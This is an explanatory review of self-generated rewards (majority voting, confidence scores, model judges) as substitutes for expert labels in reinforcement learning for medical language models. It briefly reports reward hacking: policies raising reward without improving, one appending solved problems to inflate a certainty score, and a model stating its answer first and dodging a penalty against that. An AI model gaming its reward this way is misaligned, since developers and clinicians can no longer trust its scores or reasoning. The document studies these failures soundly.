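# Self-generated rewards in place of expert labels when training language models for medicine and other professions

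## What does it mean to train a language model on rewards it generates itself?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, during which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of existing writing. Developers then train it further. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions, some procedure gives each answer a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

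In medicine, law and finance, the reward has usually depended on a qualified person's judgment. A physician, for example, marked the correct option on an exam question or picked the better of two replies to a patient. An expert label is any correct answer, preference or grade that such a person provides. A self-generated reward is a training score that needs no new expert label. It can come from how often the model's answers agree with one another, how much probability the model assigns to its own words, professional text that nobody has annotated, or a model acting as judge. These rewards often still depend indirectly on older expert labels.

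### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one complete answer sampled from it, including the reasoning. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on building training tasks automatically, gives a simple version of the training loop. The policy generates several rollouts for a question, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. A verifier gives each rollout a reward of 1 if the solution is correct and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the rewarded rollouts more likely and the others less likely, and the loop repeats with another question.

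In this loop the model learns from scores alone, without worked solutions, and it can still improve a great deal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes R1-Zero, a model rewarded only for a correct final answer and a correct format. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took 10,400 steps, with 32 questions a step and 16 rollouts a question, for a total of more than five million scored answers. Specialists could not grade that many by hand, so a run of this size needs an automatic procedure to give the reward, and any expert work has to be done beforehand.

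R1-Zero learned through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced for an earlier mathematics model to make training cheaper, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) recounts. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how well the policy ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same question. If r is the reward of one rollout, and the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group, the rollout's advantage is

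A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If a model produces eight rollouts for a medical examination question and five pick the right option, the rewards are five 1s and three 0s, with a mean of 0.625. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.234, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.484. Each correct rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about +0.77, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about −1.29. Before rounding, the eight values sum to zero. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives this formula for the standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts. Software that divides by one fewer would give +0.72 and −1.21, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

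GRPO then applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, raising or lowering those tokens' probabilities. It clips the ratio between each token's new and old probability to limit how far one batch can change the policy, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

The division produces the largest advantages on questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes as a bias of the method. For example, if only one rollout in eight is right, it gets about +2.65 while the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. When all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a later variant, DAPO, that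 leaves out such groups.

Without an answer key, the training program in the medical example could give a 1 to every rollout that matches the most common answer in the group and a 0 to the rest. With the same five-to-three split, the five still get +0.77 and the three still get −1.29. If the five are right, the update is identical to the one an expert's key would have produced, but if they share a mistake, it pushes the policy towards that mistake just as hard. The formula takes the reward r as given, so the debate over self-generated rewards is almost entirely about r.

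### Where the reward can come from

The main sources of the reward r came into use one after another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used people's rankings of answers to train OpenAI's InstructGPT. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced part of the human feedback with a model's judgements. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the learned reward model with a direct check of the answer and called this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Other methods also drop the answer key, and by 2026 there were enough of them for *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) to sort them into families.

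To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. A reward model learned to predict their rankings, and its predictions then served as the rewards for reinforcement learning. The 31,000 prompts in that final stage had no human labels, so the contractors' rankings influenced it only through the reward model.

A reward is verifiable when a program can compute it by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running submitted code against tests. DeepSeek used only rewards of this type for R1-Zero because it had seen learned reward models fail in large runs through reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without getting better at the task. Pan and colleagues rate rule-based rewards low on both annotation cost and hacking risk. The rating for hacking risk seems fair, but the rating for annotation cost assumes that the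 correct answers are already available, as they are for multiplication. For a clinical question, an expert has to work out the answer first, which takes the time that self-generated rewards are meant to save.

A model can also grade an answer or choose between two. On open-ended questions, it may use a rubric, a list of criteria written by people or another model. To reward helpfulness in R1, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers. It compared each pair four times, with the order shuffled to offset any preference for position. DeepSeek then trained a reward model on the 66,000 pairs it kept. It used this reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use led to reward hacking.

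The judge may even be the policy itself. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, justify this by arguing that judging a text is easier than writing it. They asked models from the FLAN-T5 family to write sentences containing a given set of words, and then asked the same models whether the sentences did so. The two smaller models were about 15 percentage points more accurate at judging than at writing. Training on self-assigned scores raised accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 31.23% to 37.09%. On summaries and translations, though, the model's choice between two answers correlated only weakly with standard quality metrics (0.16 to 0.29).

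Rewards based on agreement or confidence need no judge. A majority-vote reward, as in the altered example above, treats the most common answer as a pseudo-label, which training takes as correct although no expert has confirmed it. A certainty reward rises with the probability the policy assigns to its own output. He and colleagues call both rewards "intrinsic" because the signal comes wholly from the policy. They note that both assume consistent or confident answers tend to be right, and they expect such rewards to be limited by what the model already knows. Pan and colleagues use a largely overlapping category, "self-reward", which they rate as low in annotation cost and high in hacking risk.

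The remaining source is unlabelled text, which He and colleagues class as external because it exists independently of the policy. One method they describe, RPT, hides the next token of an ordinary document and rewards the policy for predicting it. Another, RLP, has the policy write out its reasoning before it predicts, and bases the reward on how much the reasoning improved the prediction.

This resembles pretraining, and both are called "self-supervised", but they reinforce different things. At each position in a document, pretraining raises the probability of the token the author actually wrote. The model generates no text to be scored. In reinforcement learning, the policy first generates a rollout, and the reward makes that rollout more or less likely. RLP uses the document to check the rollout, but it reinforces reasoning that doesn't appear in the document. With majority voting, even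 the check comes from the model. A majority vote among eight rollouts doesn't offer the assurance of a cardiology textbook, whose author presumably knew the subject.

Most of these sources can score a whole answer or, with a process reward model, each step of its reasoning.

### What "label-free" leaves in place

An expert can contribute to training in several separate ways. If a hospital wants a model that gives discharge advice, its physicians could write the questions patients ask, write the correct answers, say which of two answers they prefer, set the criteria for a good answer, or build the test used to judge whether the finished model is useful. Each task has its own cost, and a method that removes the need for experts in one may still require them for the other four.

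Constitutional AI trained an assistant to be harmless "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs". This removed one expensive human input but kept several others. Researchers wrote the roughly ten principles by which the model judged harm and, by their own account, chose them in a fairly ad hoc way. Crowdworkers wrote the provocative prompts while trying to get earlier models to say something harmful. The assistant had already learned to be helpful from human feedback before this training began. The preference model that supplied the final reward combined AI judgments of harm with human labels for helpfulness, and crowdworkers compared the finished models.

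Of the inputs to this kind of training, questions most often go unmentioned. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) points out that majority voting and certainty rewards still require a supply of well-formed questions, so people have to write questions instead of answers. The paper's own system removes that need too. Given a single prompt naming a topic, a proposer model invents problems and a solver model attempts each one several times. The solver earns a reward for answers that match its majority answer. The proposer earns a reward of 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers agree, which keeps the problems from being too easy or too hard. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations.

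Those percentages come from tests outside the training loop, on 4,096 generated multiplication problems and a published set of 100 equations with known answers. A comparison run that used a format reward reached 55.3% on the equations, so much of the algebra gain may come from how the model presents its answers. Measuring agreement among the solver's answers could not have revealed this.

Readers can assess any claim of training without labels by asking who wrote the questions, who wrote the answers, what the judge was trained on, and who checked the result. The table lists this information for four of the systems above.

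| System | Who wrote the questions? | Who wrote the answers? | What trained the judge? | Who checked the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues) | Crowdworkers, for the harmful prompts | The model, revising its own drafts | Model verdicts under human-written principles, plus human helpfulness labels | Crowdworkers |
| R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Authors of mathematics, coding and logic problems | The same problem sets, through answer keys and tests | No judge, only fixed rules | Benchmarks with known answers |
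| Self-grading (Pang and colleagues) | Authors of existing datasets | The model | Only the model's earlier training, which for FLAN-T5 included many labelled tasks | Benchmarks with known answers |
| Self-questioning, arithmetic and algebra (Chen and colleagues) | The model, from one topic prompt | The model, by majority vote | No judge, only a vote count | Generated problems and a published benchmark |

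The column about the judge is the easiest to get wrong, because a reward can come from inside the model and still depend on labels. For example, Pan and colleagues classify as "self-reward" a method that computes a score from the policy's internal activations, using a small added component trained on answers marked right or wrong.

Mathematics also differs most from the professions in the last column. A computer can produce 4,096 multiplication problems with their answers in a moment and for free. Physicians have to write a test of discharge advice, or at least vouch for the answers, however little the training rewards cost.

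## Why look for a substitute for expert labels?

The most common complaint about expert labels is that they cost too much. *CARE* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls medical annotation costly, slow and often impossible to scale. In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), who work for a medical data company in Shanghai, describe the cost of using senior specialists as extremely high. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of process reward models in medicine, 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals checked 14,982 items. A second physician reviewed nearly every check, which brought the work to roughly 350 readings per physician. If physicians had graded 14,982 rollouts by hand, they would have covered 29 of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps. An answer key requires less expert work because one label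 can score any number of rollouts, but writing a single clinical answer can mean reading the patient's chart.

Hospitals also can't share patient records freely for labelling. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract diagnoses from chest X-ray reports. They chose models small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, because sending reports to an outside company's model raises privacy concerns. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled their 2,000 training reports, which came from a public collection without patients' identities. A hospital couldn't as easily send its raw records to GPT-4o. Privacy is therefore a reason to use rewards that the model being trained can compute on site, rather than an outside model as judge.

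Even a good set of labels from one hospital may not suit another. In the reports that radiologists labelled for Wei and colleagues' tests, lung opacity appeared in 33% of one collection, 76% of another and 98% of a third. The figures are rough because each sample had only 50 to 100 reports, but a model tuned to the first collection would have to handle a very different mix of cases in the third.

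Expert labels can also depend on which guideline the expert follows. To compare opioid prescriptions, clinicians convert each drug into an equivalent dose of morphine. A patient on 80 mg of methadone a day is taking the equivalent of 960 mg of morphine under the 2016 guideline from the US Centers for Disease Control, which multiplies by 12, but 376 mg under the current guideline, which multiplies by 4.7. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that some US states still publish the older rule, so two careful physicians could label the same case differently and each cite a guideline.

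Rare diseases barely appear in the labelled data. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Medical Reasoning with Knowledge-enhanced Data Synthesis*, report that only 22% of the questions in existing medical datasets need real reasoning and only 3% of those concern rare diseases, so about seven questions in a thousand meet both conditions. When they trained two models on 43,000 labelled questions, Qwen3-8B gained 6.7 points on general medical tests and 5.0 on rare-disease tests, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.7 and 2.9. The rare-disease tests were easier for both models before training, which left less room to improve, so scarcity may not explain the whole difference.

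The last reason is that models may now be as good at at least some tasks as the people who label their answers. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to patients' questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers checked the answers section by section for factual errors, and so did GPT-5. Medical experts then ruled on the disputed sections. By the resulting standard, a single annotator had found 21% of the errors and GPT-5 had found 71%.

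The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5, because its objections helped decide which sections the experts saw, and the experts read its comments before ruling. The experts never saw most of the errors that both GPT-5 and the annotators overlooked. Still, new GPT-5 runs that were not used to choose the sections also found far more errors than a single annotator. All three groups of annotators, including the medical professionals, missed most of the errors.

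### How far experts agree

Cecil and Freedman measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. For the first group of annotators, alpha was about 0.15. That group included people with no clinical training, but the medical experts agreed no better. Two of them independently judged 114 of the disputed sections. Both saw an error in 90 sections, both saw none in 2, and they disagreed on the other 22. They agreed 81% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.05.

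The two figures are consistent because the experts said "error" in 202 of their 228 rulings, or 89%. Two people who each flagged 89% of sections at random would agree about 80% of the time (0.89 × 0.89, plus 0.11 × 0.11), so the experts' 81% is barely higher. The sample is small. It also consists of sections that somebody had already disputed, so experts would presumably agree more on ordinary text, but developers most want expert labels for disputed cases.

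Experts show similar disagreement when they choose between two answers, the kind of label used to train InstructGPT's reward model. Two board-certified radiologists compared pairs of model-written explanations for 50 of Wei and colleagues' reports. One had no preference in 3 cases, and the other had none in 21. They agreed in 20 of the 29 cases where both had a preference.

Incomplete labels can also make a good system look useless. Only 2% of GPT-5's error reports counted as correct when measured against the sections on which Cecil and Freedman's first annotators all agreed. The figure rose to 90% after the medical experts had ruled on the disputed sections. MedExpert, an earlier dataset annotated by specialists, had the same problem. When GPT-5 reported an error that the original annotators had let pass, new medical experts agreed with GPT-5 in 78% of cases, although these experts used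 a broader definition of error.

### Errors in the answer key

Even exam questions, which come with official answers, can be faulty. Physicians who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, found questions in the widely used MedQA set that depend on a photograph or heart tracing missing from the dataset. An item in another set, MedMCQA, begins "Sho structured primi gravida has height less than" and offers four heights. The opening words are probably a corruption of "short-statured". The physicians couldn't tell what the question meant, but a training program would still reward a model for giving the official answer.

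In a study first released in December 2025, Ye and colleagues traced errors of this kind from the answer key into a trained model. They studied MedCalc-Bench, a set of about 11,000 questions that require a model to read a patient's notes and work out one of 55 clinical scores, such as the risk of stroke. To produce the benchmark's "gold" answers, GPT-3.5 matched patients to scores, GPT-4 pulled the relevant facts out of the notes, and hand-written code did the arithmetic.

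Each stage produced some errors. GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin in one case and recorded a physiologically impossible value. One question asked for the fluid needs of a 1.1 kg cat, using a formula meant for humans. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), a separate audit, corrected more than 20 errors in the code. One formula had the molecular weight of bilirubin as 548.66 instead of 584.66, and another multiplied where it should have divided. A mistake in the code can affect every patient whose score depends on that code.

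To estimate how many labels were wrong, Ye and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the 1,047 test answers from the patient notes, with web search and a code interpreter but without the original labels. Five copies worked on each question, and a new label usually required the same result from four of them. This settled 887 questions. Of these, 220 had a new answer that differed from the old one by more than 5%, and another 66 were labeled as having no computable answer. Together, these two groups make up 27% of the test set. An earlier pass, in which Gemini checked the original labels and their derivation, had flagged nearly the same share.

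Three physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases, one physician per case, mostly without seeing either label. The new labels matched the physicians' answers in 37 cases and the old labels matched in 10. Ye and colleagues call 27% a minimum because the 160 unsettled questions are probably the hardest. The 27% figure could also be a little high, since the 10 matches suggest that some flagged labels were correct.

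The experiment trained two identical copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 questions, using a form of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. One copy's rewards were based on the old labels and the other's on the new. Before training, each scored 28% on the physicians' 50 cases. Late in training, the copy with the new labels averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%, a gap of 13.5 points. On the 887 settled questions, the gap was 8.7 points.

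Both gaps probably overstate the benefit of the new labels. The two sets of labels disagreed on all 50 cases, so the choice of label mattered most there. The answers to the 887 questions came from the same procedure that had labelled the better copy's training data. These problems matter less on MedQA and two later revisions of MedCalc-Bench, where the advantage was about one point. The errors clearly carried over into training, but they seem to have done little harm on tasks beyond this benchmark.

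### What a substitute has to match

Given these findings, self-generated rewards only have to compete with an answer key that has mistakes in it, perhaps one that another model helped to write. Mistakes in a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Ye and colleagues estimate that the original labels understated the accuracy of four leading models of early 2026 by 16 to 23 points.

The new labels were pseudo-labels chosen by a vote among five copies of Gemini, and physicians had checked only a few dozen of them. A model trained on them still did better than one trained on the published key. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to do without experts, but the published key came largely from GPT-4, so the experiment didn't compare a model's labels with a physician's. It also doesn't show that a policy can label its own training questions, because Gemini was much stronger than the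 8-billion-parameter policy and could look up the scoring rules.

Expert disagreement also does not show that a model's answers are as good as an expert's. Two physicians might differ on 19 of 100 replies to patients, all of them borderline cases about how urgently to recommend a visit. A model might also differ from the first physician on 19 replies, but miss a dangerous drug dose in five of them. Its agreement rate would be the same as the second physician's, but only the second physician would be fit to replace the first. In Cecil and Freedman's data, medical experts saw an error in 173 of the 834 disputed sections where GPT-5 had reported none, including some errors that the human annotators had caught.

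Experts' mistakes are also easier to find, because a second physician with different training has a fair chance of noticing what the first one missed. Five copies of Gemini that all misread a scoring rule will agree on the wrong answer, a weakness that Ye and colleagues acknowledge in their method. A fair test of a substitute therefore needs several experts per case, who don't see the model's answer and can say that a question is unanswerable. But most datasets in this field offer only one label per question.

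### From answer keys to fewer labels

Researchers began with the labels they already had. *MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied R1-Zero's recipe, with PPO as the algorithm, to Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with no instruction training. It was trained on 10,178 MedQA questions, which come from medical board examinations. The reward was 1 for the correct letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted reply.

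For comparison, they also trained the model by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce the correct answers directly. The two methods did about equally well on new MedQA questions, but reinforcement learning did about 8 points better on 818 health questions from a different test, MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to reason in a way that carries over to unfamiliar questions. They may be right, but some of the 8 points may reflect the benefit of thinking before answering, because the fine-tuned model had learned to answer without any reasoning.

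Partway through training, the model began to open its "thinking" with a statement such as "The correct answer is C" and then justify that choice. When Zhang and colleagues penalised this, it gave the answer early in other ways. They suspect that multiple-choice questions encourage this because the correct answer is already among the options.

Zhou and colleagues argue that any reward based only on the final answer can reinforce faulty reasoning, because a lucky guess earns a reward for the whole rollout. They propose hiding the question, showing the model its own reasoning and asking for the answer again. The rollout earns a reward only if the original answer is correct and the model can recover it from the reasoning alone. This should catch reasoning that is unrelated to the answer, but a rollout that began by stating the answer would presumably pass. The method also still needs a correct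 answer for every question.

Later work has relied less on experts for training. Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their training set and needed radiologists only for the 200 test reports. After supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels, further training with GRPO improved accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, and the best small model came close to GPT-4o. GRPO helped less when the models were tested against GPT-4o's labels instead of the radiologists', and it no longer helped the best small model. Wei and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-4o made the same mistakes in the test labels as in the training labels.

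Jin and colleagues took their broad quality standards from experts and published guidance, then had language models write the questions and rubrics and score the answers used to train a reward model. Li and colleagues used the policy's own majority vote as the answer key for 43,000 synthetic questions in the first stage of training, but still used 43,000 human-labelled questions in the second.

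## How can a model's agreement with itself, or its confidence, become a reward?

Li and colleagues' majority vote needed only the policy's own rollouts. A computer can't measure correctness without an answer key, but it can count matching answers, which is the basis for agreement rewards, and read the probabilities the policy gave to its words, which is the basis for certainty rewards.

### Rewards from agreement

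Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used majority voting for test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it will be tested on, without their answers. The policy writes N rollouts for a question, and a program extracts the final answer ŷᵢ from each. If y is the most common answer, the reward is

R(ŷᵢ, y) = 1 if ŷᵢ = y, and 0 otherwise

They used N = 64 rollouts for the vote and trained on 32 of them to save computation. Strictly, this is a plurality vote, because the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes.

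Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score on GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Some of the gain in mathematics probably came from learning to finish replies within the token limit. Before training, a smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels, and its replies averaged 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2% and its replies averaged 624 tokens. The gain shrank from 45 points on the easiest level to 17 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on harder problems to the model's lack of prior knowledge.

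Matching answers is simple for numbers and harder for words, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" ought to count as the same vote. EMPO, a method from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, sorts G rollouts into groups by meaning. Two rollouts share a group if each implies the other. Pattern-matching rules do the sorting for mathematics, and a small language model can do it for free-form answers. The reward is the rollout's share of the vote:

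rᵢ = |c| / G

Here |c| is the number of rollouts in the same group as rollout i. Suppose eight rollouts answer A five times, B twice and C once. The table gives both rewards and the advantages GRPO computes from them.

| Answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | Meaning-group reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 5/8 | +0.76 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | 2/8 | −1.07 |
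| C | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 1/8 | −1.68 |

EMPO gives minority answers more reward than majority voting does, but GRPO scores each reward relative to the group average. That average is 0.469, so answers with rewards of 2/8 and 1/8 both get negative advantages. C's advantage is more negative than under majority voting, so if C was the one rollout that recognised a rare disease, EMPO pushes the policy away from it harder.

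When answers are scattered, EMPO can reinforce the second most common answer, which majority voting would penalise. For example, if sixteen rollouts give answer A four times, B three times and nine other answers once each, B's reward is 0.188 and the average is 0.133, so EMPO reinforces B along with A.

EMPO, named after entropy minimisation, measures disagreement with the semantic entropy H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of rollouts in group c. With natural logarithms, H is 0.90 in the eight-rollout example. It would be 0 if all eight agreed and 2.08 if all eight differed. EMPO skips questions where H is very high, because the answers are probably guesses, and questions where it is very low, to avoid overconfidence.

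Zhang, Wu and colleagues call the method fully unsupervised. The reward uses no labels, but they used reference answers and a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to help select the 18,000 free-form training questions. They dropped questions with very long reference answers and those on which Llama-3.3-70B wrote more than 4,096 tokens.

Another variant asks the same question in two wordings. In Co-Reward, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, later extended under that title, the policy answers both the original question and a paraphrase. The most common answer to the paraphrase, y′ᵥ, becomes the pseudo-label for the original, and the most common answer to the original, yᵥ, becomes the pseudo-label for the paraphrase:

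- reward for rollout yᵢ on the original = 1 if its answer matches y′ᵥ, and 0 otherwise
- reward for rollout y′ᵢ on the paraphrase = 1 if its answer matches yᵥ, and 0 otherwise

If A wins under both wordings, this is the same as ordinary majority voting. Suppose instead that the original gives the five-two-one split above, while the paraphrase gives five Bs and three As. Training then rewards the two Bs on the original and the three As on the paraphrase. This keeps an answer that depends on the wording from reinforcing itself, but training still reinforces a mistake that survives rewording.

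A second version takes the vote from a model whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the policy's past parameters, so the current policy can't immediately change its own pseudo-labels.

### When a majority deserves trust

The classic argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If voters choosing between two answers are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among 9 of them is right about 73% of the time, and among 65 about 95%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong at those same rates.

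Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a formula for the two-answer case. The probability that the vote produces a wrong label is

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

B is 1 if the policy's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. V is the chance that the sampled majority differs from that most likely answer. With m rollouts, each correct with probability ρ, V is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), which shrinks quickly as m grows.

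More rollouts therefore help when B is 0. When B is 1, the formula reduces to U = 1 − V, and more rollouts make the label worse. At ρ = 0.4, a vote over 9 rollouts still picks the right answer by luck 27% of the time, but a vote over 65 does so only about 5% of the time.

The policy samples each rollout independently, but they all share the model's misconceptions, so 64 rollouts are more like one physician answering the same question 64 times than like a panel of 64 physicians. If most of the pretraining documents on methadone conversion used the older conversion factor, nearly every rollout might use it too, and all of those votes would be wrong under the current guideline.

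Wang and colleagues say that this shared bias generally can't be detected without outside supervision, because a unanimous mistake looks like a unanimous correct answer. Their method addresses only the sampling error. It makes smaller updates on questions where the vote was split, and it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also warns that voting can amplify noise when the consensus is weak, and its method reinforces an answer only if the agreement passes a strict test.

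When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with a small share of the votes if the wrong answers are widely scattered. Scatter also means that fewer rewards are wrong when the vote picks a wrong answer. Zuo and colleagues found that at the start of training on the AIME, the vote picked the correct answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. They call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 113, three of eight rollouts answer 204, and the other five give five different wrong numbers. The vote chooses 204, but those five rollouts still correctly get a reward of 0.

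The 92% figure makes the signal look better than it is. With a correct answer key, all eight rollouts would have received a reward of 0, and the policy would have learned nothing from the question. The vote instead gives three of these wrong rollouts a positive advantage.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that majority voting discards every minority answer, however good its reasoning, and that on hard problems the majority may reflect a systematic bias. Agreement should therefore work best where the policy already leans towards the right answer and its errors have no common cause, as with arithmetic slips but not with errors that come from an outdated guideline.

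### Rewards from confidence

At each step of a rollout, the policy assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A certainty reward summarises how concentrated those probabilities were. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, built a method called Intuitor on a measure named self-certainty:

self-certainty = −(1 / (|o| · |V|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(|V| · pᵢⱼ)

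Here |o| is the number of tokens in the rollout, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability the policy gave to token j at position i. The score is 0 if every token was equally likely at every position, and rises as the probabilities become more uneven. Intuitor replaces r in GRPO's advantage formula with this score and changes nothing else.

He and colleagues list the main alternatives. The token-entropy reward is the negative of the average uncertainty per token:

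r = −(1 / |o|) Σᵢ Hᵢ, where Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

The sequence-probability reward is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that the policy wrote, p(o₁) × p(o₂) × …, so it heavily favours short answers. If every token had probability 0.9, a 10-token answer would score 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003. A related reward averages the logarithms of those probabilities, which gives both answers the same score, −0.105.

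These measures can disagree. For a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, self-certainty is 0.43 and entropy is 0.94. If the probabilities change to 0.70, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, as they might when only two drugs remain plausible, self-certainty triples to 1.32 and entropy falls to 0.70, but the first token's probability stays the same. Self-certainty depends heavily on how little probability the policy gives to the unlikely tokens.

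A certainty reward also doesn't depend on what the other rollouts answered. In the five-two-one example, the single C could get the highest reward if the policy wrote it with the most confidence. When all eight rollouts agree, the policy learns nothing from a majority vote, but self-certainty still ranks them. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which can turn tiny differences in certainty into full-sized advantages.

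Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with seven rollouts per problem. Intuitor raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, while training with true answers or with a plurality vote raised it to 63.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with true mathematics answers lowered it to 8.5%. The least encouraging result for professions that depend on knowledge was on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Intuitor raised that score only from 37.7% to 37.9%, while true answers raised it to 40.3%.

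The method assumes that confident rollouts tend to be correct. Zhao and colleagues base this assumption on earlier findings that models are less confident on unfamiliar tasks, and they tested it on MATH-500. Correct rollouts had significantly higher self-certainty than wrong ones, and the gap was clearest in the model trained with Intuitor. But the two groups overlapped, which leaves room for many confident mistakes.

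Which model computes the score also matters. When a frozen copy of the starting model computed self-certainty, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append an already solved problem to its answer, which raised the reward while accuracy fell. Scoring with the current policy avoided this in the experiments.

The assumption looks weaker outside mathematics. Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), who work on cybersecurity and finance, warn in *Less Data Approximates More* that self-certainty can stay high throughout a wrong line of reasoning. They compared training methods on three cybersecurity tests and one of general knowledge. With only part of the labelled data available, Intuitor, which rewards confidence, averaged 49.4%, about the same as GRPO with true answers (49.2%). With all of it, Intuitor reached 50.7%, clearly below GRPO's 57.0%.

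Ma and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's confidence in its final answer grows as the reasoning proceeds. Four experts judging blind found that poorly supported conclusions were concentrated among rollouts where confidence hardly grew. Strong growth didn't reliably mean better reasoning, so the check is only useful for rejecting rollouts.

### How the rewards compare

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the same mathematics problems with several of these rewards. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GSM8K contains school word problems, and AMC contains competition problems.

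| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 52.9 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 57.1 |
| Self-certainty | 80.2 | 80.7 | 50.8 | 54.2 |
| Token entropy | 80.2 | 87.2 | 49.5 | 54.9 |
| Majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 56.9 |
| Vote across paraphrases | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 60.0 |

On MATH-500, training with any of the label-free rewards came within three points of training with the true answers. The large jump on GSM8K is suspicious, because a model that solves 72% of competition problems should solve more than 28% of school ones. It had probably been losing marks for how it presented its answers. On MMLU-Pro, majority voting gained almost as much as true answers, and the two confidence rewards gained less than half as much. The paraphrase method did best there, but its developers ran the comparison.

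*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely four self-generated rewards matched the reward from the answer key, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500.

| Reward | Cosine similarity (higher is better) | Mean absolute error (lower is better) | Mean squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Entropy-based | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Model-based | 0.17 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
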